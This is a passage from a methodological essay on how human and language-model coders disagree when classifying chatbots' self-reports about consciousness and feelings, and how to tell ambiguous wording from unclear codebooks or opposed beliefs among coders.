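The order of the patterns seems to have mattered less than the paper's discussion implies. The discussion attributes changes in a fifth of the labels to the order, but the counts in the methods appendix point to another cause. Recoding the stored answers reproduced only 80.4% of the original labels for the base version of OLMo 2, the version before assistant training. Across the models, 11,416 answers that had matched no pattern now matched one, and only 16 changed the other way. Reordering the patterns can't make an unmatched answer match, because an answer that matches no pattern in one order matches none in any order.

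In the appendix, coding only the first sentence reproduced at least 98.2% of the original labels for five of the six sets of answers. The original run evidently used only that sentence, while the later run used the whole stored text. Human coders could disagree in the same way if one of them skims. The curiosity answer, for example, does not express doubt until the third sentence, so a coder who stopped after the first would have no reason to consider "uncertain".

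### A choice between one and zero

The model coder that Berg and colleagues used could assign only 1 or 0, with no option for uncertainty. Its instructions were to code purely intellectual discussion of the question as 0 and even a minimal direct description of an experiential state as 1.

A plain "I do not know" should get a 0, which is defensible as long as readers don't take 0 to mean "denies". Answers that describe something and then question it are harder to code. For example, "There is a kind of engagement here, though I can't tell if it's felt" could get a 1 because it contains a minimal description, or a 0 because the chatbot declines to say whether the state is *experiential*.

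The results for Claude 4 Opus suggest that the model coder had difficulty with such answers. When Claude 4 Opus received the question with no preamble, the coder gave all 50 answers a 1. But one of the sample answers printed for that condition begins, "In this interaction, I cannot identify a clear subjective experience", and adds that it remains unclear whether the processing feels like anything. Under a strict reading of the prompt, this answer should get a 0. It closely resembles the answer ending "I genuinely don't know", which the paper prints as a denial.

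The samples are excerpts, so the missing parts may have contained clearer descriptions of experience. The prompt's wording could also be responsible. It contrasts reporting an experience with engaging "at an intellectual (not first-person) level", and a coder might count any searching first-person answer as a report of experience. In the control conditions, the rates for this model were 82% after it had written about Roman history and 22% after it had written about consciousness, although the printed samples from both are similar hedges.

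Berg and colleagues suggest that the question didn't trigger a trained disclaimer when nothing before it had mentioned consciousness. That may be right, but inconsistent coding of hedges could produce a similar pattern. Their main result doesn't depend on which explanation is correct. If the coder had given the hedges a 0, the control rates for Claude 4 Opus would have been closer to those of the other six models, and the contrast with the self-focus prompt would have been sharper. They report that the coder gave stable results when rerun, but a coder can give stable results and still miscode hedges.

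Applied to the same answers, the three sets of rules give these results:

| Answer | DeTure | *Who Put the I in AI?* | Berg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I do not know whether I am conscious" | Hedge | Denial | 0 |
| "Maybe, I don't know" | Hedge | Hedge or denial | 0 |
| Claude 4 Opus: "Maybe nothing, maybe something faint or alien" | Hedge | Hedge | 0, printed as a denial |
| The curiosity answer | Hedge or engagement | No match | 1 or 0 |

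Only the curiosity answer is ambiguous. The other three express uncertainty quite clearly, but different rules still give them different codes. Published denial rates may therefore differ as much because of how the rules treat clear uncertainty as because of ambiguous answers.

### Consistent answers that are hard to code

A model can be consistent and still hard to code, like a chatbot that always gives the curiosity answer. Mythos 5.1 may be a real case. Anthropic had a language model judge how consistent Mythos 5.1's positions were across interviews on the same topic, and the average score was 7.53 out of 10, where 8 means essentially the same position. On a scale from 1 to 7, Mythos 5.1's average rating of its feelings about its circumstances was 4.41, slightly above neutral. The rating differed by only 0.69 between an interviewer who pushed for positive answers and one who pushed for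 negative answers.

Yet Anthropic describes the model as frequently hedging and listing considerations instead of taking a specific stance, so a coder has to decide what stance, if any, the list expresses. The ratings are easier to record, but a rating of 5 from a model that adds "I may only be saying this because of my training" raises the same question about scope as the sentence about enjoying its work.

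Some answers that look difficult to code are only vague. In three longer interviews, with access to internal documents, Mythos 5.1 put the probability that it is a moral patient at 25% to 35%. The meaning of that answer is clear. Coders could class it as "uncertain" because it leaves the question open, or as leaning toward no because the range is below 50%, and a single codebook rule would settle which category to use for every such answer.

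Anthropic announced the successor to Mythos 5.1 on November 9, 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the new system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found few surprises in its welfare assessment. The figures for 5.1 are therefore probably still a reasonable guide to how Claude models answer, though the exact percentages may have changed.

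People don't fully agree about consistency either. Prestes had ten annotators read 80 pairs of answers, each pair containing one model's two answers to the same question. They rated the consistency of the two self-descriptions from 1 to 5, ignoring accuracy and style. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.553, although they found the task fairly easy, rating its difficulty at 2.6 out of 5 on average. Some pairs were clearly consistent and others clearly inconsistent, so agreement on the intermediate ones was probably lower.

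Prestes also reports a much higher figure, 0.928, for the reliability of the ten annotators' average rating. The two figures are compatible. The reliability of a single annotator, on a measure called the intraclass correlation, was 0.564, and a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of ten:

$$\frac{10 \times 0.564}{1 + 9 \times 0.564} = 0.928$$

Another ten similar annotators would produce nearly the same averages, just as two very large panels of coders would usually reach the same majority. But the individual annotators would still disagree as much as before. Someone who saw only the 0.928 could easily conclude that readers have no trouble with these self-descriptions.

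Ambiguity could explain some of the disagreement. Suppose a model writes "I don't have preferences like yours" in one answer and "I prefer short questions" in another. These are inconsistent only if the first denies all preferences rather than just human ones. But the annotators compared answers instead of coding each one separately, so we can't tell from their ratings how often a single self-report has two readings.

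Prestes's tests of automatic measures suggest that comparing the wording of answers is a poor way to find ambiguous or inconsistent ones, since two self-descriptions can share almost every word and still differ by a "not". Word overlap had almost no correlation with the annotators' average ratings (0.07), and a measure of similar meaning did hardly better (0.08). A program that judges whether one text follows from another had a correlation of 0.80.

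### Which studies publish individual codes

To find contested answers, a researcher needs to know which code each coder gave to each answer. These studies of self-reports mostly lack that information. Berg and colleagues used one model coder and report percentages with sample excerpts. DeTure describes a single set of labels and doesn't report how often the human checkers disagreed with it. Anthropic publishes averages, rates and the interview questions.

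Prestes comes closest to publishing individual human judgments. The paper states that its prompts, code and anonymized materials from the human evaluation are public. The judgments are ratings of consistency between two answers, so they would help identify pairs on which readers disagree, but they don't include codes such as "affirms" or "denies".

*Who Put the I in AI?* releases every stored answer with three columns of labels: the original labels and two sets made by recoding the stored text with the patterns in different orders. A reader can treat the columns a little like three coders and find every answer where they differ. This search would find "Maybe, I don't know", which is clear to any human reader, but would miss the curiosity answer, which is labeled "other" in every column because it matches no pattern.

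## What disagreement among language-model coders shows

Few studies of self-reports publish each coder's codes, so a researcher looking for answers that coders disagree on usually has to collect new codes. A dozen language models can code the curiosity answer in a minute, and the researcher can see whether they disagree.

Model coders can disagree in several ways. Different models may assign different codes to the same answer, perhaps because their training differed. One model may assign different codes from run to run, because text generation involves some randomness. Models may also agree with one another but differ from people, which suggests that the models share a reading that many people don't. The largest study of whether such disagreements help locate ambiguous texts comes from political science.

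### Fourteen tasks from political science

Nakamura and colleagues repeated text-classification tasks from 14 published studies. From each study they took 100 random texts and one yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent. Thirteen models coded the texts, ranging from Mistral 7B, a small model from 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Three doctoral students, who also wrote the paper, coded the same texts. The students had no training and didn't discuss hard cases, because the models couldn't have shared any understanding reached that way. The study also recruited 165 crowd workers, who coded 20 texts each.

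To measure how much the models disagreed about a text, the study uses Gini impurity. If $p$ is the share of models that answer "yes", then

$$G = 2p(1-p)$$

This is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. It is also the probability that two models drawn at random from the panel give different codes, if the same model can be drawn twice. With 13 models, a 12–1 split gives 0.14, an 11–2 split gives 0.26 and a 7–6 split gives 0.50.

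The students' alpha ranged from 0.87 for attacks on an opponent to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament. The study divides the tasks into two groups of seven, according to whether alpha was above or below 0.4:

| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average alpha among the students | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between models and students, without Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
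| Gini impurity among models where the students agreed | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Gini impurity among models where the students split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

Disagreement among the models was about three times as high on texts the students disagreed about. The models also agreed with individual students about as well as the students agreed with one another.

However, an average of 0.25 is roughly what an 11–2 split produces. The models may have split evenly on some of the texts that divided the students, but then they must have been nearly unanimous on others. The published averages suggest that in the less reliable tasks, two students gave different codes about 25% of the time and two different models about 15% of the time. In the more reliable tasks, the figures were about 13% and 12%. The models may have made fewer slips, or they may have agreed on readings where people differ. The totals fit either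 explanation.

Subject knowledge didn't remove the disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues asked five specialists with doctorates to code 20 texts from each of two tasks, the ten on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second, which is not far above chance when there are only two codes. The sample is small, but it suggests that the models didn't disagree only because they lacked subject knowledge.

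The same pattern was weaker among crowd workers. Their Gini impurity averaged 0.24 on the texts that divided the models least and 0.38 on those that divided them most. They disagreed a fair amount even about easy texts, and in 11 of the 14 tasks they matched the students less well than the models did.

Models can also disagree because the codebook is unclear. In one contested text, a minister thanks a colleague for running "such an effective campaign". The sentence is clear, but coders have to decide whether a routine parliamentary courtesy counts as emotive rhetoric. Nakamura and colleagues group ambiguous texts and ambiguous coding rules together, which suits their purpose. A researcher who wants to know whether a self-report is ambiguous has to separate the two, and can't do that from the amount of disagreement.

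General features of the wording also do little to predict disagreement. The study tested six, including hedges, negations and pronouns with several possible referents. None reliably predicted disagreement among the models, and only text length predicted it among the students. Coders may instead disagree about a text because of where it falls relative to a particular category boundary.

The students who coded the texts had a hypothesis about the results, and they reconstructed the codebooks from the published articles with a model's help. Both facts limit the study, but the second is probably a minor problem, because the pattern also appeared in three other datasets with codebooks written by other researchers. In a study of nostalgia in European party politics, for example, Gini impurity among the models was 0.16 where the original human coders agreed and 0.30 where they didn't.

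A more important limit here is that none of the texts were AI self-reports. Companies train their models in how to talk about AI consciousness, and this training is more likely to affect how the models code another chatbot's claims about consciousness than how they code a speech about maternity care.

### Rewriting a codebook

In one of the 14 tasks, coders judged whether advice from American officials during Cold War crises discussed the adversary's domestic politics. Alpha among the students was about 0.27. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. When the students recoded the same texts, alpha rose to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the students. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse than before, perhaps because the new instructions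 were more complex.

The students had already coded these texts once, so some of the improvement could have come from a second reading. The crowd workers are a better test because they were randomly assigned to the old or the new codebook. Ten workers used the old version and 12 used the new one on the same 20 texts. Gini impurity among the workers was 0.42 with the old codebook and 0.29 with the new one. Their agreement with the students was only slightly higher with the new codebook, at 66% compared with 60%, and that difference could be chance.

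Missing rules evidently caused much of the disagreement in this task. Some remained even with the better codebook, which gave an alpha of 0.64, just below the usual cut-off of 0.667.

If missing rules are a common cause of disagreement, texts that divide models are a good place to look for them. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* tested this on transcripts of tutoring sessions. Six models coded 6,595 remarks using an early codebook. Experts then labelled some of the remarks that had divided the models and explained their choices, and a language model revised the codebook accordingly. Models matched expert labels 64.9% of the time with the revised codebook, compared with 57.8% with a codebook that experts had refined over six months of weekly meetings.

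Disagreement among the models showed where the codebook needed work, but experts had to decide what the new rules should be. The study also tried two automatic methods of improving the instructions without expert labels, and both produced worse results than the unrevised early codebook.

### One model, several runs

A researcher with only one model coder can run it several times and look for answers whose code changes. Nakamura and colleagues tried this with seven open models, running each one ten times on every text at a temperature of 1, which allows considerable randomness. The table shows how often a model changed its code at least once:

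| Model | Texts on which the students agreed | Texts on which the students split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 1.9% |

Only the first three models show a statistically significant difference. GPT-OSS 20B is the most informative, but it still gave the same code ten times on about 60% of the texts the students disagreed on. Gemma 3 27B did so on 98% of them, so rerunning it would reveal almost none of the students' disagreement.

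Changing the instructions worked better. The study made 64 versions of each prompt by including or omitting six components, such as the classification rules and the description of the data. For six of the seven models (all but Mistral 7B), the codes varied more between prompts on texts that the students disagreed about. For Gemma 3 27B in the more reliable tasks, Gini impurity across the prompts averaged 0.06 where the students agreed and 0.16 where they disagreed. A model that rarely changes its code when rerun can therefore still change it when the prompt changes slightly.

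When a self-report study relies on one model coder, stable results across reruns are weak evidence that the answers were clear. Berg and colleagues report this stability for their coder, but rewording its instructions would have been a harder test.

### Models that agree with each other and not with people

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared model judges with people on chatbot answers in eight Indian languages. The questions concerned health, finance and everyday life. Three people and five models scored 1,182 answers on three scales, and the table gives the average correlation between the scores of two judges:

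| Scale | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On linguistic acceptability, the models agreed with each other as much as people agreed with each other, but their agreement with people was 58% of the human level. The figure was 66% for hallucinations and 88% for task quality (whether an answer met requirements that a judge could check). In a separate test, judges chose the better of two answers to a medical question. The gap was larger there, with kappa averaging 0.445 between models and 0.128 between models and people.

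A researcher who saw only the models' scores couldn't detect this problem. Adding models wouldn't solve it, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that the average of several models' scores moved toward what the models had in common rather than toward the human scores.

These results may not carry over to self-reports. Scoring answer quality in Odia or Tamil is quite different from deciding what an English sentence claims, and the models may be weaker in those languages. The study also classes hallucinations as a subjective matter, which is a little surprising. The political-science results show no comparable gap between models and people. Still, the study shows that models can agree with each other as much as people do while missing much of what people respond to.

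*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes one way this could happen. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a model settles on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, such as "hate speech" or "qualified", and bypasses the discussion through which people would normally work out what the term should mean. The paper notes that researchers who code interviews by hand sometimes put awkward passages under a temporary "miscellaneous" heading and return to them later. If a model codes all the passages first, the researchers may never return to the awkward ones.

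They also warn that different models may interpret an ambiguous term in the same way. "Feeling" is an obvious candidate. If every model coder applies the word only to states that are felt, none will code the curiosity answer as "affirms", and a reader of the results won't learn that one of the three human coders chose that code for a good reason.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure how often models reduce ambiguous terms to one meaning. They also accept that a model often has to choose an interpretation to be useful. The political-science results show that models don't always choose the same interpretation, since they disagreed more on texts that people also disagreed about.

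Shared readings make agreement among models less informative, but they needn't do the same to disagreement. Take 1,000 self-reports, of which 200 are ambiguous. Because the models share many readings, they split on only 60 of the ambiguous answers, along with 40 of the 800 clear ones. These numbers are invented, but they show the effect:

| | Ambiguous | Clear | Share that is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
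| Models split | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Models agree | 140 | 760 | 16% |

An answer on which the models disagree is three times as likely to be ambiguous as one picked at random. An answer on which they agree is only slightly less likely to be ambiguous than average, and most ambiguous answers are ones the models agree on. Disagreement is therefore stronger evidence that an answer is ambiguous than agreement is that it is clear.

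The result for disagreement depends on competent models. If a weak model misapplies the codebook at random, many clear answers will end up in the top row. Nakamura and colleagues recommend dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another. For the bounds they propose on final results, they also have people assess a random sample of texts for ambiguity. The sample needs to be random because a researcher who rereads only the answers on which the models disagreed would miss the 140 ambiguous ones on which they agreed.

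### Model coders on statements by AI systems

Three recent studies used language models to code AI-written text, and two of them involve AI systems' statements about themselves. In each study, much of the disagreement among the coders seems to come from their habits.

Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, examined posts on Moltbook, a site resembling Reddit that is meant for AI agents. They wanted to know when agents make claims about AI agents as a group. A post made a "strong claim" if it identified with AI agents collectively, as in "we agents", and also did at least two of these things:

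- claimed that agents share a situation or experience
- set agents apart from others, such as humans or AI companies
- made a judgment about what agents are owed, obliged to do or threatened by

Qwen3.5-397B coded 1,706 posts, and Claude Sonnet recoded a sample of 100, half of which Qwen had coded as strong claims. Kappa was 0.72 for identifying with agents and 0.70 for a shared situation, but 0.52 for setting agents apart and 0.41 for judgments about what agents are owed. Kappa for the strong claim as a whole was 0.37. Combining codes probably lowered agreement, because disagreement about one part can change the final result.

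The direction of the disagreements is more informative than kappa. Claude Sonnet confirmed 19 of the 50 strong claims and added none, so all 31 disagreements went the same way. If the models had disagreed because each post had two readings and either model might pick either one, some disagreements should have gone the other way. It seems much more likely that Claude Sonnet required stronger evidence.

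Qwen coded 5.7% of posts as making strong claims, but the figure would be about 2% if Claude Sonnet confirmed the same proportion of Qwen's strong codes throughout and still added none. Cha and Kim originally planned to compare Qwen's codes with a hand-coded set but used the second model instead, so there is no human standard for judging whether either model was too strict or too lenient. They also can't confirm that every account belongs to an AI agent, and a claim about agents in general isn't always a self-report, meaning a statement about the writer's own states.

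The validation study by Kutsyk and Zieliński is closer to the coding of ordinary self-reports. Six raters checked its model coder, GPT-5.4 mini: the first author, three volunteers and two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol.

The first author and the two stronger models agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.64 to 0.66, but with the model coder at only 0.41 to 0.61. Unclear self-reports alone should have made these three raters disagree with one another about as much as they did with the coder. Kutsyk and Zieliński conclude that the coder's errors are systematic. It gave about 25% more "yes" codes than the human majority, so it was probably too lenient. The volunteers' majority agreed with the coder even less, at a kappa of 0.31.

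Agreement was worse when the coder had to classify a model's correct description of its quirk as broad, such as "I tend to say things that are not true", or narrow, such as an admission to getting one particular capital city wrong. Kappa between the coder and the majority of all raters was 0.15. For a model trained to tell obvious lies, the coder counted 420 broad descriptions in 500 answers, while the raters' judgments imply about 110 to 150.

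The stronger models weren't interchangeable either. In the same exercise, raters could mark an answer as not describing the quirk at all. Given the same instructions, one of the two AI raters marked 2 of the 36 answers this way and the other marked 8. The first author marked 10.

These corrections changed the levels more than the comparisons. The study mainly compared two methods of getting models to describe their quirks, and the same method did better in six of seven settings after correction. A researcher who only wants to know which of two models denies feelings more often may be able to use a lenient coder, if it is equally lenient with both.

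Model coders may also neglect some of the available codes. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tried to make an Italian model, Minerva-7B, correct factual mistakes by altering its internal activity. Two annotators, one of them originally a language model, sorted 50 of its answers into five categories, such as "corrected", "unchanged" and "degraded". The language-model annotator used only three of the categories, while one human annotator used four and the other used all five, so Davide and Collovà replaced it with a person.

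Kappa on the five-level scale then rose from 0.42 to 0.54, although one passage gives the new figure as 0.45. With the labels reduced to "corrected" and "not corrected", kappa instead fell from 0.76 with the model to 0.68 with two humans. The model had been good at this main distinction but poor at the finer ones.

This comparison is small and imperfect. One of the two labels the model never used was originally called "no regression", which was easy to misunderstand, and Davide and Collovà renamed it "already correct" after the first round. The new name could account for some of the improvement. The other unused label, "degraded", applied to only three of the 50 answers in the final count. The answers were about facts, such as who painted the *Mona Lisa*, so they weren't self-reports.

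Even so, the study suggests that counting how often each coder uses each code is an easy check for anyone coding self-reports. A model coder that never chooses "uncertain" could agree very well with people on clear affirmations and denials but miscode every hedge. The overall kappa might hardly change, since hedges can be as rare as they are in DeTure's data.

### Letting the models discuss it

Human coders often settle disagreements by talking, and several studies have had models do the same. Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, used two copies of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The copies read texts from education, law, sociology and medicine and marked each code as "present", "absent" or "undecidable", one code at a time. They discussed each disagreement for up to three rounds and, if they reached agreement, wrote a new rule for similar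 cases. Both then recoded all the texts with the discussions and new rules added to their instructions.

The two copies agreed with a kappa above 0.85 on every code, but their F1 scores averaged only 0.68 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. F1 measures accuracy by combining the share of true cases that a coder finds with the share of its positive codes that are right, and a perfect score is 1. Two copies of one model will naturally agree often, so a high kappa between them is weak evidence that they are accurate.

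After the discussions, accuracy was higher for codes the models had argued about at greater length, and lower for codes where they had resolved more of their conflicts. Kim and Mitchell suggest that arguing over borderline cases clarified what each code covered. Another possibility is that when a code is easy to apply, the models may disagree only about a few very hard cases, which they would argue about at length without reaching agreement. Accuracy would then be high even without discussion. The study covers only 20 codes, and its associations don't show which explanation is right.

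The discussions were rather repetitive. In one, the models argued about whether "what about negative harmony" was a question or just an invitation to discuss, and each kept restating its view. Models asked far fewer questions than human coders typically do, so they seldom tried to find out why the other coder read the text differently. This is a serious drawback when coding self-reports, where two coders may disagree because they mean different things by "feeling".

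Giving the models different personas doesn't seem to improve accuracy much. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025) tested discussion with six open models, varying the persona pairs and the temperature. Both affected whether and when the models reached agreement. Discussion was more accurate than a single model for only one model and one code, at a low temperature and with an assertive persona in the pair, and the gain was small. The study concludes that such discussions are more useful for exposing ambiguity and prompting changes to the codebook than for improving accuracy. Researchers who use discussion should save each model's original codes, because the final codes won't show where the models disagreed.

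## Does persistent disagreement show that the answer is ambiguous?

Suppose coders still divide over an answer after a researcher has corrected the slips, clarified the codebook and brought in new people. It is natural to conclude that the answer is ambiguous. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. Careful coders keep splitting on the answer, and fresh coders split on it too.
2. Slips and unclear rules don't explain the split.
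3. The coders' fixed tendencies, such as strictness about "affirms", don't explain it.
4. If none of these explains the split, the wording does.

If a researcher has ruled out the other causes of persistent disagreement, it follows that the answer's wording supports more than one code. But this is an argument by elimination, so it fails if the researcher has overlooked another cause or ruled one out too quickly.

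### How much a repeated split proves

Careful coders can disagree because of chance mistakes. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021), which is about improving guidelines for crowdworkers, gives the usual reply that coders will rarely make mistakes on the same item if mistakes are infrequent and independent. How often they do so depends on the error rate.

Take 1,000 answers that coders can code only as "affirms" or "denies". Suppose 200 are ambiguous and divide coders evenly, while coders err 10% of the time on the other 800. A panel of five can split 3–2 in either direction. For an ambiguous answer, the chance of this is

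$$20 \times 0.5^5 = 0.625$$

and for a clear answer it is

$$10(0.9^3)(0.1^2) + 10(0.9^2)(0.1^3) = 0.081$$

The table shows how many 3–2 splits to expect, with a further column for coders who err 30% of the time:

| | 200 ambiguous answers | 800 clear answers, 10% error | 800 clear answers, 30% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 split in one panel | 125 | 65 | 353 |
| 3–2 split in two separate panels | 78 | 5 | 156 |

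With a 10% error rate, 125 of the 190 answers that split coders 3–2 are ambiguous, so an answer with that split has about a 66% chance of being ambiguous. If a fresh panel also splits 3–2, the chance rises to about 94%. With a 30% error rate, the chance is only 26% after one split and 33% after two, because coders with that error rate split 3–2 on 44% of clear answers.

Even with 10% error, a 4–1 split provides almost no evidence about whether an answer is ambiguous. It occurs on 31% of ambiguous answers and 33% of clear ones, so observing one lowers the chance of ambiguity only from 20% to about 19%.

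An error rate of 10% is realistic for careful coders. Chew and colleagues estimated typical rates of about 7% and 18% for the VariErr data, depending on the definition of error. But a 10% average can include a few clear answers that coders often get wrong. Suppose coders err 40% of the time on 100 of the 800 clear answers and 6% of the time on the other 700. The average is still about 10%, but the chance that an answer is ambiguous is now 61% after one 3–2 split and only 70% after two. Hard answers split 3–2 nearly as often as ambiguous ones, so more panels would confirm that coders disagree about an answer but would do little to show whether it is ambiguous or just hard.

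### Slips and missing rules

Rereading catches many slips, but people remain somewhat inconsistent. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), annotators scored some images again after five months. Their new scores correlated at 0.79 with their earlier ones, while different annotators' scores correlated at about 0.67 in the full dataset. Individual inconsistency therefore explains some, but not all, of the disagreement between people.

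Unclear rules are harder to exclude as a cause of disagreement, because no codebook is complete. Someone can always say that one more rule would have made the coders agree, and sometimes they're right, as Nakamura and colleagues found when they rewrote the Cold War codebook. But *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) cites a study of text and image labelling in which better guidelines and quality control were not enough to resolve ambiguous cases.

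An extra rule can end the disagreement by defining a code, for instance by counting claims about purely functional states as "affirms". In that case, the disagreement came from the codebook. A rule can also end it by telling coders how to read particular words, for instance to treat "I feel drawn to" as functional. Such a rule chooses one meaning for the words, and if coders can't agree without it, the words probably have more than one.

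The curiosity answer probably needs both. If functional claims count as affirmations, the coder who chose "affirms" has a good case. But defining "affirms" won't settle whether "functions like curiosity" is a functional claim, and the coder who chose "denies" would dispute that it is.

### Looking for the two readings

Even if the researcher has excluded other causes of disagreement, the answer's wording alone may not be responsible. *In Search of Ambiguity* describes ambiguity as an interaction between an item and the guidelines. For example, "I don't know that I feel anything" divides coders between "denies" and "uncertain", but if the only codes were "affirms" and "doesn't affirm", everyone could agree on "doesn't affirm". The researcher can still conclude that the answer is ambiguous, but has to name the codebook, because the same answer can be clear in a study that uses a different one.

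A more radical objection comes from Krippendorff, whom Nakamura and colleagues cite for the view that texts have no qualities independent of their readers. If readers supply the meaning, it seems odd to attribute a split to the wording rather than to them. But fluent speakers share most of the conventions of their language, so any of them can recognise both uses of "I don't know that", whatever they believe about AI. Other splits occur only because some readers hold a belief that others reject. The argument depends only on this difference, which can exist even if texts have no meanings of their own.

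One could also define ambiguity as disagreement, which would make persistent disagreement show ambiguity by definition. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) defines the ambiguity of a policy as the expected disagreement among a diverse group of raters about how it applies to particular cases. That makes sense for laws and rules, where conflict over particular cases is the practical problem. It works badly for self-reports, because "No, I am not conscious" would count as ambiguous if enough coders refused to accept it as a denial.

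A better approach is to look for the two readings directly. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected pairs of sentences that linguists had judged ambiguous, with a rewrite for each reading. One pair began with "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car", followed by a sentence stating that the cat was not hit. When asked how the second sentence related to the first, seven of nine crowdworkers chose "neutral" and two chose "contradiction". All nine chose "neutral" when the first sentence began with "I'm worried" instead, and all nine chose "contradiction" when it began with "I'm sorry to share that".

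Across the ambiguous examples, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) rose from 0.12 for the original sentences to 0.67 for the rewrites. The crowdworkers also accepted a true reading as possible 96.7% of the time, compared with 46.7% for a decoy. The decoys were paraphrases made by translating the sentence into Yoruba and back. Since the crowdworkers accepted nearly half of them, acceptance alone is weaker evidence than the rise in agreement. The linguists had already selected the examples for ambiguity, so the study shows what happens when wording causes disagreement, but not how often it does.

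A researcher could run the same test on a contested self-report such as "I don't know that I feel anything". If coders split on the original but agree on plain rewrites that each state one reading, the original is very probably ambiguous. If they also split on the rewrites, their disagreement has another cause.

### Two camps

Coders may keep disagreeing about a clear answer because they hold different beliefs about machines. Suppose half of all coders are convinced that no program can feel anything, while the rest take a chatbot's statements about its feelings at face value. The chatbot writes, "I felt joy when the proof worked." Coders who take the chatbot at face value code this as "affirms". The others think the joy can only be a figure of speech and choose "uncertain" or even "denies". Rereading the answer changes nobody's mind, and new coders will also split as long as both beliefs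 are common.

The premise about fixed tendencies is supposed to exclude this, but the usual corrections can miss it because they estimate how strict a coder is across all answers. A belief about machines might have no effect on how someone codes "I prefer short questions" but a large effect on how they code "I felt joy", so correcting for general strictness would leave most of the problem. Chew and colleagues point out that expertise could produce a similar pattern, with specialists in one group and novices in another.

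More panels won't distinguish ambiguous answers from clear ones that coders disagree on, either. A clear answer on which two equal camps of coders disagree will split a panel 3–2 as often as an ambiguous answer that divides coders evenly. If 200 of the 1,000 answers are ambiguous and another 100 are clear but divide the camps, repeated 3–2 splits cannot raise the chance that an answer is ambiguous above two in three.

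It isn't clear how common such camps are. At the end of their survey, Kang and colleagues asked the 123 participants how likely it was that Claude 3 Opus had subjective consciousness:

| Rating from 1 (completely unlikely) to 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 | 18 | 37 | 38 | 19 |

Opinions varied a lot, but 61% of participants chose 3 or 4, which looks more like one broad range of views than two opposed camps. The participants had just read 99 passages by the model, which may have influenced them. Coders recruited from philosophy or AI research might be more polarised than the South Korean public.

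### Testing for camps

Several tests should come out differently depending on the cause of the split:

| What the researcher does | If the wording is ambiguous | If two camps are responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes the same words to a human or a fictional character | The split remains | The split shrinks |
| Hides who is speaking | The split remains | The split shrinks |
| Gives coders a plain rewrite of each reading | Coders agree on each rewrite | The split remains |
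| Compares many AI self-reports | Coders change sides between answers | The same coders keep siding together |

Matched statements are probably the most informative test if the same people code every version. Kaiser and Enderby used a similar design on models, asking "Is it true that humans have subjective experiences?" and the same question about language models and about "you". To test coders, a researcher could attribute "I felt joy when the proof worked" to a mathematician, a robot in a novel and a chatbot. Someone who thinks no real machine can feel joy can still accept that the robot in the novel does. If coders choose "affirms" for the mathematician and the robot but split over the chatbot, their beliefs about real AI systems are the likely cause. The researcher should space the versions far apart, or coders will notice the repetition and try to be consistent.

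Researchers who have kept each coder's individual codes can check who sides with whom without any new coding. Suppose ten coders split 5–5 on each of two answers. If their choices on the two answers are unrelated, the chance that the same five people choose "affirms" both times is 1 in 252. Researchers should also compare how the coders coded human statements, because coders who are strict about everything will keep siding together too.

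There is good evidence that knowing who wrote a text can change judgments of it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models evaluate 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models agreed closely when they didn't know the source, but their agreement broke down when the researchers attributed the statements to another model or to a person of a stated nationality. A human participant in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) thought a text was well written but marked it down after learning that AI had helped write it, because it now seemed to lack "a soul". Both studies asked for evaluations, though, and a judgment about what a text claims should depend less on who wrote it.

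*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) proposes a similar test for beliefs about AI consciousness. Observers would see the same system through different interfaces. If their estimates of its consciousness changed sharply, that would reveal something about how people attribute consciousness, rather than a change in the system. Likewise, if changing only the stated speaker changes the codes, the words alone can't explain the difference.

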